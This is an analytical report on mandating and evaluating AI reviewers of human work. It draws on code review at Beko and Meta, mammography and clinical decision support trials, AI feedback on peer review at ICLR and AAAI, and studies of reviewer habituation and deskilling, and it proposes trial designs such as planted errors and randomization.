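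An earlier study, *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024), examined 4,335 code changes at Beko, a home appliance maker that had introduced an AI reviewer based on GPT-4. Developers marked 73.8% of the reviewer's comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change. But the average time to close a change rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, an increase of about 42%.

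Most of that time is probably waiting, so developers didn't necessarily work 42% longer. The trend also differed between the three projects studied, and a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Beko had also started requiring authors to record what they did about each comment, which takes time. Current AI reviewers are better than GPT-4, but a company should still measure whether review saves time before cutting the hours set aside for it.

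### Giving reviewers more time, or less to check

The most direct remedy is to schedule more review time. In the Microsoft survey, only 31% of respondents had used or seen efforts to assign more people or hours to review. One interviewee complained that leaders plan around how quickly AI writes code without accounting for the time it takes to review it. If an organization can't spare the hours, it can limit how much work it sends to reviewers. Some Microsoft teams block changes above a certain size or don't request a review until the code passes its tests.

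Authors can also deal with the AI's findings before a colleague reviews the work. Developers at Microsoft rated this remedy highest, and Newman and colleagues recommend requiring it. An engineering manager they interviewed tells everyone to run the team's AI reviewer before submitting a change, then later asks the same AI the same question to see whether they did.

In the example, this rule moves the three minutes of checking comments from the reviewer to the author, who may need less time because they should know the code. But the reviewer still has only 7.5 minutes per change, so the rule recovers less than a third of the 10.5 minutes lost. It saves more time if it also removes rounds of correction or leads authors to drop changes that weren't worth submitting.

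The rule depends on the author understanding the work. Among Microsoft developers, 49% said it had become more common for authors to be unable to explain or justify a change, and 26% said it had become less common. An author who doesn't understand a change can pass every finding to the AI that wrote the code and let it edit until the AI reviewer reports no more findings. The change would then arrive with every finding resolved, even though nobody had read it.

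An organization can make this harder by asking the author for a short note on what the change is for and why they rejected any of the AI's findings. The reviewer could read the purpose before looking at the code and the rejected findings afterward, so that the AI doesn't steer their attention. The software also has to keep each change open until the AI has commented. At Beko, authors closed some changes before the AI reviewer had done so.

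### Sending only risky work to people

Letting some work through with less human reading, or none, saves more time. Meta has gone furthest in this with its RADAR system, described in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026). Code changes per developer at Meta had risen by 51% over a year, mostly because of AI, and a falling share of them got a review within 24 hours.

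RADAR applies several filters in turn, and a change that fails any of them goes to a person:

- It checks who or what wrote the change, and excludes sensitive areas such as open-source code.
- A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause a production incident. By default, human-written changes qualify only if they are among the 5% with the lowest predicted risk. The limit is 20% for most AI-written changes and 50% for those from approved sets of AI instructions with a good safety record.
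- A language model reads the code. It must place every part of the change in a category considered safe, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least 8 out of 10.

Approved AI-written changes wait for a set period, during which a person can still reject them. For human-written changes, RADAR first checks whether the author can release the code and have a colleague review it later. It then applies stricter criteria to determine whether the change needs a colleague's review at all.

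By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and released 331,720. Developers undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were one-fiftieth as common. These figures are weak evidence that skipping human review is safe, because RADAR picks changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. Both rates would be low even if its language model contributed nothing. A fair test would randomly assign half of the changes that passed the filters to human reviewers.

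Adams and colleagues also say that safety held up when Meta relaxed a risk limit from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, but they report incident rates only for all the changes together, so readers can't compare the periods before and after. The time saved is also unclear. They report that the median time to close a change fell by "over 330%", but a duration can't fall by more than 100%. Their other figure, a 35% reduction in median review time, is plausible, but easy changes would probably have needed less time anyway.

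Each of Meta's divisions can set its own limits. One has effectively switched off risk prediction for automated changes and relies on the language model. A system with several filters can therefore end up with fewer of them where people most want speed.

### One reader or two in breast cancer screening

Mammography provides much stronger evidence that AI can direct human attention well. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening in which an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the examinations that scored 10, and one read the rest. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

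With the AI, radiologists had 44% less reading to do and found 29% more cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The final results, published in 2026, cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening and the next one due. The number of interval cancers is a good measure of what screening missed.

| | With AI | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
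| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The difference in interval cancers could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the results are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as no worse, and the trial met that standard with far less reading. The higher share of cancers detected is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031).

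In the experiments on automation bias, the British readers who did much worse on cancers the AI missed saw far more of these cancers than occur in ordinary screening. MASAI suggests that the gain on other cancers more than makes up for any loss on the ones the AI misses.

The MASAI trial can't show how much the AI's marks contributed and how much came from dividing the work by its scores, because radiologists had both. More importantly, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial tested removing the second human reader from mammograms that the AI scored as lower risk, so it doesn't support removing the only human reviewer, which RADAR can do.

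### The cost of leaving safe work unread

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* applied the AI version used in MASAI to past mammograms from Norwegian screening. The AI scored about 13% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening below 10. In MASAI, one radiologist would still have read those images. Without that radiologist, screening would have missed those cancers unless the AI's marks led to a recall.

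A newer version of the AI cut that share to 6.5%. But with both versions, about 55% of interval cancers scored below 10. Radiologists had also missed those cancers, and some may not have been visible yet, so it's unclear how many a second reader would have caught. Still, a better AI can improve a great deal on the cancers radiologists find while hardly improving on the ones they miss.

Leaving work unread can still catch more errors overall, because people can spend longer on the rest. Let *s* be the share of errors in the unread work. Let *d₁* be the share of errors that people find when they read everything quickly, and *d₂* the share they find in what they read when they have more time. Leaving the work unread catches more errors if:

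*s* < 1 − *d₁*/*d₂*

Suppose the developer with 40 changes reads only half of them, spending 15 minutes on each instead of 7.5, and this raises the share of errors caught in the changes read from 30% to 45%. The developer then finds more errors overall as long as the unread half contains less than a third of them. If the AI chose the unread half at random, it would contain half of the errors, and the developer would find only 22.5% of the total. These detection rates are invented, and a real calculation should give more weight to serious errors.

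The AI's mistakes about what is safe are also hard to discover, because nobody reviews the work it marks as safe. People could read a small random sample of the work that would otherwise skip review. This takes little time and gives an estimate of *s*, though very rare failures would need a large sample.

Reading routine work also teaches people how the whole system fits together. One Microsoft interviewee called code review their main way of understanding what is happening in the product, and hesitated to automate it for that reason. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of knowledge acceptable for now because RADAR handles unusually simple changes, but they expect that this may change as it takes on more. A reviewer who sees only the riskiest tenth of the code may eventually lack the background to judge it.

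### Sign-off by a senior colleague

Requiring senior sign-off adds human review instead of reducing it. According to the Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* (2026), Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president at Amazon, set out this requirement for junior staff's AI-assisted changes in a briefing note. The reported rule followed a nearly six-hour outage of Amazon's website and shopping app in March 2026. Amazon denies having such a rule and said its review of the website's availability was part of normal business.

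The role of AI in the outages is also disputed. Internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that reference was gone by the time of the meeting, according to CNBC reporting cited by Fortune (2026). An earlier outage followed changes by Amazon's own AI coding tool, but Amazon attributed it to user error.

Even if Amazon's actual policy differs, the reported rule shows the limits of this remedy. It gives the extra work to the people with the least spare time, although a senior engineer may spot dangers that a junior one can't and usually has the authority to stop a release. If five junior engineers each submit ten changes a week, about the rate at the company He and colleagues studied, a senior engineer with five hours a week for review has six minutes per change. PC Gamer's *Amazon owns up to needing more human oversight over AI code*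 makes a similar objection, noting that Amazon had laid off more than 30,000 employees since October 2025.

The label "AI-assisted" is also a poor way to choose which work gets a second look. At the company whose output doubled, about 90% of changes carried an AI label by the end, so requiring sign-off on junior staff's AI-assisted work would cover nearly everything they produce. Sign-off is more practical for changes that could take down a service many customers rely on, whether a person or an AI wrote them.

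### Who feels responsible

When an author, an AI and a reviewer all handle the same work, the author and reviewer can each assume that the checking happened elsewhere. One Microsoft interviewee described authors who submit whatever their AI produced and expect other people to be the "checks and balances." Another wouldn't run an AI review on a colleague's code, because they would then be responsible for verifying everything in the review.

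*Engagement in Code Review* (Alami et al., 2025) compared how engineers respond to reviews from colleagues and from a language model. Engineers described review by colleagues as a kind of social contract in which the whole team answers for the code. When a language model reviewed their work, they still felt accountable, but to their own professional standards rather than to one another. Newman et al. cite earlier work by Alami and two coauthors that links the weaker sense of shared responsibility to the lack of reciprocity and human contact.

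A conscientious engineer may work just as carefully under either arrangement. The change matters more for someone who is tired or in a hurry, because the unpleasant feeling of letting down a colleague doesn't arise with an AI. This is inferred from what engineers said about their motives, and the interviews can't show that anyone missed more bugs as a result.

The Microsoft survey offers some evidence against a general decline in responsibility. Of the respondents, 31% said that authors now ignore their comments less often, while 24% said it happens more often. On balance, respondents also said that respect for reviewers' time had improved. The interviewees, chosen mostly for their heavy review loads, had the opposite impression. Perhaps the problem mainly affects the people who do most of the reviewing, whom a survey of all developers would largely miss.

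Teams can at least make it harder for people to assume that someone else has read the work. An author can state which parts they checked themselves, and a reviewer can approve only the parts they read. If a reviewer has time to read only the payment code in a large change, they can approve just that code, so the team can see that the rest still has to be read.

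## Testing a mandate before relying on it

It is hard to predict how people will respond to an AI reviewer, so an organization should try a mandate on some of its staff before imposing it on everyone. Penda Health, the clinic network in Nairobi, has tested nearly the same tool twice. Physicians who read the clinical notes saw an improvement both times, but neither study found a clear benefit to patients.

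### From advice on request to automatic checks

The first version of Penda's AI tool, introduced in February 2024, gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button and chose what to ask about. The quality team audited 100 random cases, rated 85 of the AI's responses 4 or 5 out of 5, and found no harmful responses. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often did not act on correct advice.

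In January 2025 Penda switched to automatic checks with green, yellow and red results. Korom and colleagues report that the timing took several attempts. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had usually explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Early versions also raised red alerts for gaps in the patient's history that clinicians at Penda couldn't realistically fill, so Penda relaxed the threshold for those alerts. The first screens showed nothing when the check found no problems, so clinicians waited in case a warning was coming, until Penda added a green checkmark.

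### The 2025 rollout

Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics from January 30 to April 18, 2025. The study reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. The AI also checked the notes of clinicians without access, but in "shadow mode", which meant that Penda stored the results and nobody saw them during the visit. This let Penda compare how often each group's work would have triggered a warning.

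In the first month, clinicians got training but little follow-up. Between 35% and 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning, whether or not the clinician could see it. Penda's staff watched clinicians use the tool and found that many of the AI's responses arrived too late to be useful, so engineers cut the average delay to under three seconds. From March, colleagues at each clinic coached clinicians on using the tool. Penda also told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved and how they ranked against their peers. Unresolved warnings fell to 20% of visits for clinicians with the AI and stayed at 40% for those without it.

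A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the AI.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction from March |
|---|---|---|
| History taking | 17% | 32% |
| Tests ordered | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% | 13% |

The first-month reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors could easily be due to chance. Making clinicians acknowledge red warnings apparently had little effect on its own. The coaching probably helped, but the software also became faster and clinicians had a month's practice, so the study can't separate their effects.

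Clinicians' habits also changed. The share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that saw the warnings, and stayed between 45% and 50% in the other group. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned to write notes that the AI was less likely to flag. The estimated reduction in treatment errors was 13% when physicians rated the visits and 19% to 22% when OpenAI's models did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that writing for an AI reader could explain such a gap.

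Ranking clinicians by unresolved warnings also rewards them for agreeing with the AI. By the end, the clinicians with the lowest rates left no red warnings unresolved. Because some warnings are wrong, a clinician who leaves none unresolved may be giving excellent care or may have stopped disagreeing with the AI.

The study found no significant difference in how patients felt about a week later. Of those who answered a follow-up call, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, but only about 38% answered. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the AI and 13.0 minutes without it. OpenAI, which makes the model that Penda used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

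### The 2026 randomized trial

Researchers from outside Penda then led a trial designed to measure effects on patients' health, though three of the 2025 study's Penda authors also worked on it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the AI. Clinical officers are practitioners with a three-year diploma who deliver much of Kenya's primary care. Those in the trial treated 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

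The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a patient coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Six Kenyan family physicians decided which cases counted as treatment failures, without knowing which group the clinician was in.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. Yet the adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure in the AI group. The adjustment accounts for differences between clinics and between clinicians. The two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, with clinicians who had the AI seeing 73% of the trial's patients at one clinic and 13% at another. If failures are more common at some clinics, the difference in raw rates partly reflects where patients were treated.

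The adjusted result is compatible with anything from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures, but that figure is the drop in adjusted odds, and the AI group had slightly more failures.

The trial was large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, but not a modest improvement. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

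Two weeks is also too short for some benefits to show. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because it was beating fast. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the boy home, his cold might well have cleared up within 14 days, and the error could have been absent from the trial's main outcome.

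The physicians also rated notes from 2,000 visits. With the AI, the odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so the ratings may partly reflect the AI's writing. Several measures of clinicians' actions showed no clear change. Among patients with a fever, 76% got antibiotics in the AI group and 79% in the other. Clinicians newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% and 5.5% of the adults assessed, respectively. Spending on antibiotics did fall, by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost.

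Earlier use of the tool may have reduced its measured effect. The trial began four days after the 2025 rollout ended, so some clinicians in the group without the AI had probably already used it for weeks. If they had learned from it, the two groups would have differed less.

### What clinicians did with sound warnings

The physicians also examined 1,000 AI responses that had raised a red alert. They judged 49.4% definitely safe and appropriate, 42.4% mostly so, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The physicians considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified.

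Clinicians followed only part of the advice, or none of it, in at least 521 of the 716 unjustified decisions. That minimum assumes they were wrong in all 195 cases where they followed the advice fully. They ignored it completely in just 232 cases, so they followed it in part in at least 289 of the unjustified decisions. They often acted on one piece of sound advice and left out another that mattered. Many of these cases would look like successes in a log that records only whether someone changed the work after a warning.

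This finding differs from the experiments in which people followed wrong advice but doesn't contradict them, because nearly all of these alerts were sound. The sample therefore provides little evidence about whether clinicians can reject bad alerts. But the finding suggests that keeping a person in charge can waste much of what a good AI reviewer finds.

The 71.6% figure may be too harsh. The physicians worked from records, while the clinician might have known that a drug was out of stock or that the patient had refused a test. The physicians had also seen the AI's advice, which could have influenced their view of the right decision.

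The larger gap is that the sample can't show how many errors clinicians missed on their own when the AI raised no concern, because every case began with a warning. The 2025 study suggests that they missed many errors. Physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits where the AI's last verdict on the treatment was green, and a diagnostic error in 21% of visits where its last verdict on the diagnosis was green.

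Those percentages combine clinicians who saw the AI's verdicts with clinicians who didn't. Comparing the two groups on visits that were green from the start would come close to measuring whether a green result makes clinicians less careful. The comparison would be imperfect because clinicians with the AI write fuller notes, and the AI's verdict depends on the notes.

### The same patients, seen by a physician

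*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) checked the AI's help against more than the written record. The study involved 21 community health workers at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patients, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the two plans without being told which was which. The researchers also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anemia to patients with relevant symptoms.

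Health workers liked the feedback. They changed prescriptions for 54% of patients and said the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians who had seen the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about 63% of the revised ones. The revised plans left out slightly fewer medicines and instructions but included more tests of little use. A labeling mistake in the first weeks limited these ratings to about 450 patients.

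The laboratory results were no more encouraging. After the feedback, health workers added 27 anemia tests and 15 urine tests, and only one of each came back positive. They also dropped 30 malaria tests that would have been negative and one that would have been positive. In that case, the AI had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, but the health worker removed the test and kept the drug.

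Academic physicians who reviewed only the records of 59 selected patients found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones, while the physicians on site found errors in 93% and 90% for the same patients. Much of the disagreement concerned high blood pressure, which the AI had encouraged health workers to treat. The academics may have understood the long-term risks better, or the physicians on site may have known that the patient wouldn't keep up the treatment. The study can't show who was right, but it shows that an evaluation based only on records can make an AI look more useful than it seems to people who saw the patients.

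Abaluck and colleagues also sorted the AI's recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's. The last column is calculated from their counts.

| Effect on the health worker's plan | Recommendations per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's | 1.98 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's | 1.32 | 34% |
| Unclear | 0.45 | 19% |

Health workers were almost as likely to follow a recommendation that moved them away from the physician's plan as one that moved them toward it. This problem is more basic than accepting too much or too little advice, because telling people to be more trusting or more skeptical wouldn't fix it. The measure is imperfect, since the physician's plan wasn't always best and another language model sorted the recommendations. The health workers also knew their plans wouldn't affect the patients, so they may have taken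 less care than usual.

Comparing a draft with its revision can also mislead anyone testing a mandate. If people write worse drafts because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes, the revision will look like a large improvement. Only a comparison with a separate group that works without the AI can reveal that the drafts got worse.

### A randomized trial in peer review

In late 2024 the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine learning conference, used AI to check its referees' reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes how the submitted papers were randomly divided into three groups, in which none, half or all of the reviews were eligible for feedback. About an hour after a referee submitted an eligible review, the AI could suggest making vague comments more specific, point to parts of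 the paper that the referee had overlooked, or object to an unprofessional tone. Referees were free to ignore the feedback.

Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received feedback. But referees who got no feedback also revised 9.4% of their reviews, so the AI accounts for roughly 17 percentage points of the 26.6%. Without the comparison group, the conference would have credited the AI with all of the revisions. Referees adopted 17.7% of the individual suggestions, as counted by a language model.

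Two researchers compared the original and revised versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. All 100 reviews came from referees who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result doesn't describe the average review. Across all reviews chosen for feedback, the feedback added 14 words on average. Authors' replies were also 6% longer, which Thakkar and colleagues interpret as a sign of greater engagement. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one eligible review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

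None of these outcomes shows whether referees found more flaws in the papers. The AI didn't look for new flaws, and it seldom commented on misunderstandings because it had to be certain of them and quote the relevant passage. Most of its suggestions asked referees to explain criticisms they had already made.

*What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 of the referees and interviewed nine. Of those surveyed, 78.4% said they had considered revising their reviews and 56.9% said they had done so. Most of those who described their revisions had added detail or clarified a comment. One wrote that they had made "some language changes, but not my decisions." More experienced referees were less likely to revise. Several referees considered their work finished once they had submitted the review, and one said the AI was "like a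 critic."

The survey's revision rate is more than twice the trial's. People who volunteer to discuss a tool are probably more engaged with it than other users. An organization that surveys a few willing users after a pilot could therefore badly overestimate how many people act on the tool's findings.

### A conference that gave every paper an AI review

At the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI-26), all 22,977 papers in the full review process received a labeled AI review alongside at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp et al., *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI did not score papers or replace any referees.

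In a voluntary survey, 53.9% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents rated the AI reviews better than human ones at finding technical errors, but more likely to dwell on minor issues. Among referees and the senior committee members who oversee them, 46.6% said the AI had found concerns that a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% said it had missed points that a person would probably have caught.

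Only 13.8% of these committee respondents said the AI review had changed their evaluation of the paper. That could mean they kept their independence or that they ignored good criticism. Every paper got an AI review, so the conference had no comparison group to help settle the question. Withholding the AI review from a random tenth of the papers would have left about 2,300 for comparison.

Biswas and colleagues ran a controlled test of the AI itself. They had a language model make copies of published papers, each with one new error, such as an unsound claim or a flawed evaluation. The conference's system found 63.9% of the 783 errors, compared with 42.9% for a model given only a single prompt. It did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). A language model also judged whether each review had found the error, so the results may favor the kinds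 of error that such models recognize.

This test estimates the AI's sensitivity. Giving the same altered papers to referees, some with the AI's review and some without, would also show how the review affects human detection.

### Whom to randomize

The simplest trial would switch the AI on for randomly chosen pieces of work. This gives precise results, but each person works under both conditions, so what they learn or stop doing with the AI carries over to their work without it. The Kenyan trial randomized clinicians to avoid this problem. Where people check one another's work, as in software, randomizing whole teams is safer, because a reviewer may otherwise receive AI-checked changes from one colleague and unchecked changes from another.

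Randomizing people instead of items makes a trial less precise, because the results for one person's work tend to be alike. If each person handles *m* items and *ρ* is the correlation between the results for any two of them, the trial needs more items by a factor of:

1 + (*m* − 1)·*ρ*

Agweyu and colleagues planned for 9,000 patients, about 90 per clinician, and divided that total by 1.5 because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes. The 9,000 patients therefore counted as 6,000 independent ones, which implies a correlation of only about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. Whether a reviewer catches errors depends much more on the reviewer than a patient's recovery depends on the clinician. With a correlation of 0.05 and the same number of cases per person, the divisor would be about 5.5. Adding reviewers therefore usually helps more than collecting more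 work from each one.

An organization should also balance the groups within each site, as Penda did in the 2025 rollout, so that differences between sites don't obscure the result.

None of these trials compared requiring AI review with offering it. An organization deciding on a mandate needs to compare three groups: one without the AI, one that may use it and one that must use it. If the group that must use it does no better than the group that may, the case for a mandate is weak, even if both do better than people working alone.

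In shadow mode, the AI can record what it would have flagged in the group working without its help, but the checkers don't see the flags. The organization has to decide beforehand what to do if the AI detects a serious danger. In Penda's 2025 rollout, a young adult with chest pain died after the AI had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. A trial can have an independent person watch for the most serious alerts and step in, and the analysis can still count those cases as errors that the checker missed.

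### What to measure

The test should mainly measure the serious errors that remain in the finished work. Assessors should not know who had the AI and, where possible, should have evidence from outside the document. This could be a second examination or a laboratory test in a clinic, or a software test that the author and reviewer never saw. Ratings of notes or reviews are still useful, but they shouldn't be the deciding measure when the AI can improve the wording without improving the work.

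Harm to patients or customers matters most but is often too rare to measure. Under the Kenyan trial's assumptions, detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2.0% to 1.5% would take more than four times as many patients as detecting a fall to 1%. Most organizations will have to use errors as their main measure and track harm as a safety check.

The trial should also record how long the work takes and what people do with each finding. It should distinguish full from partial compliance, and correct findings from false ones.

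### Adding errors that the AI misses

An organization can directly measure how well people catch errors independently of the AI by planting errors in their work. Before the trial, it creates realistic errors and runs the AI on each one several times, since the AI's answers can vary. It keeps some errors that the AI reliably flags and some that the AI reliably misses, then plants both kinds in the work of every group. People should know that the trial includes planted errors but not where they are. In clinics, the errors should go in invented cases so that no patient can be harmed. In software, an automatic block can stop the altered code from reaching users.

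Suppose the clinic plants 200 errors in each of two groups, and that its AI flags 80% of real errors.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Found, of 100 errors that the AI flags | 65 | 90 |
| Found, of 100 errors that the AI misses | 40 | 20 |
| Estimated share of all real errors found | 60% | 76% |

The last row weights the first kind of error at 80% and the second at 20%, to match their shares among real errors. Adding up the planted errors without these weights would give 52.5% and 55%, and the AI would seem to make almost no difference. With the correct weights, total detection rises by 16 points while independent detection falls by half. The clinic could try having staff record their own judgment first, and repeat the test before extending the mandate. The number of planted errors a real trial needs depends on how small a fall the organization needs to detect.

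The AI has to stay the same throughout the test, because a new version may flag errors that the old one missed. Agweyu and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o from May 2025, which is far behind current models, so their trial is a poor guide to what an AI reviewer can find now. But clinicians may well still make only partial use of sound advice from a better model.

### Switching the AI off

Near the end of the trial, the organization can switch the AI off for a randomly chosen part of the group that has been using it. These people check work with seeded errors without it, and the organization compares their detection with that of people who never had the AI. Testing how well everyone detects errors unaided before the trial makes the comparison more precise.

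Staff should know when the AI is off. They would probably notice anyway, as Penda's clinicians did when they waited for a response that never came, and relying on a missing safety check could cause harm. Staff who know that nothing else is checking their work are likely to be more careful than usual, so the period without AI shows what they can still do. To see how they work when they believe the AI has already caught the problems, evaluators can look at the errors it misses.

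Together, the two results suggest a remedy. If people do well with the AI off but poorly on errors it misses, they still have the skill but have stopped looking, and changing the order of review may help. If they do poorly on both, they may have lost the skill or never practiced it, and need regular work without the AI. A trial of a few months can easily miss a slow loss of skill, so a good result with the AI off is only a baseline for later tests.

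## Detecting a decline in human checking after launch

A trial of a few months shows how people check while the AI reviewer is still new. Their checking can get worse later without anyone noticing, because they keep approving work as before. They may look less closely at work that has nearly always been sound, overlook errors because so few remain after the AI review, or lose the ability to find errors without help.

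### Reviewers who approved more as they went on

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes that AI agents submitted to public software projects in 2025. Together they wrote 11,429 reviews over seven months. The researchers compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
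|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the change | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Reviews that asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The remaining reviews contained only comments. People who did more reviews count for more in these figures. Many reviewers did not follow the trend: between the first and second half of their reviews, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

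Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. They point out that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong approves the change and has nothing to comment on. The developers of all four main agents updated them during 2025, and nobody measured whether the code had improved. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this is the study's main limitation.

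Human-written changes in the same projects served as a control. Reviewers approved 30.7% of the AI's changes in January and 41.7% in July. Their approval of human changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so they had not become more lenient in general. However, the control can't rule out that approval of AI changes rose because the AI's code improved. It also compares whole groups, because too few individual reviewers had enough reviews of both kinds.

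The study concerns people checking an AI's work, so its approval figures don't apply to AI review of human work. But a long run of items in which a close look turns up nothing may have a similar effect in both cases. A doctor who has seen AI review clear a hundred prescriptions, apparently correctly each time, has had much the same experience as a developer who has read a hundred sound changes. The doctor would come to trust a clean result, whoever wrote the prescription. People who have to respond to the AI's findings may likewise come to accept them with less thought.

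### Errors that become rare

A good AI reviewer leaves fewer errors for people to find, which can make them miss a larger share of those that remain, even if they trust the AI no more than before. Psychologists have found that people searching images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that in the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

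Experts show the effect too. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* describes a study in which radiologists read 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer. The researchers inserted the same 100 cases into a hospital's normal screening work over many months. Only three or four of every 1,000 women screened in North America have cancer. In normal work the radiologists missed about 30% of the inserted cancers, more than double the share they missed when half the cases showed cancer.

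People who rarely find a target miss more of them partly because they stop searching sooner and are less willing to call a doubtful shape a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of these misses to drifting attention. The effect is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they hadn't looked at.

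Before the clinic introduced the AI, one prescription in 20 contained an error. Among prescriptions the AI leaves unflagged, about one in 87 does, and a better AI would lower that rate further. The experiments used pictures and mostly compared much larger differences in frequency, so we can't tell from them how many more errors staff would miss in prescriptions or code. But warning staff not to over-rely on the AI is unlikely to help, since the effect appears even in people who have no AI.

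### Whether people lose the skill

The best-known evidence that AI can erode a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen, then used it on some days and switched it off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all highly experienced, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. This six-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

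The decline may still have another cause, because the study was observational and included no centers that went without AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program in January 2022, so the centers could take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, and their patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.

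Other results also make the findings harder to interpret. Even with the AI on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a smaller share than before the AI was introduced. The loss of skill may have outweighed the AI's help, or something else may have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter that shares the study's title, argue that doctors may simply have moved their attention to other parts of the job. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that people need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply printed alongside, three of the study's authors say they designed it to generate hypotheses and call for rigorous trials.

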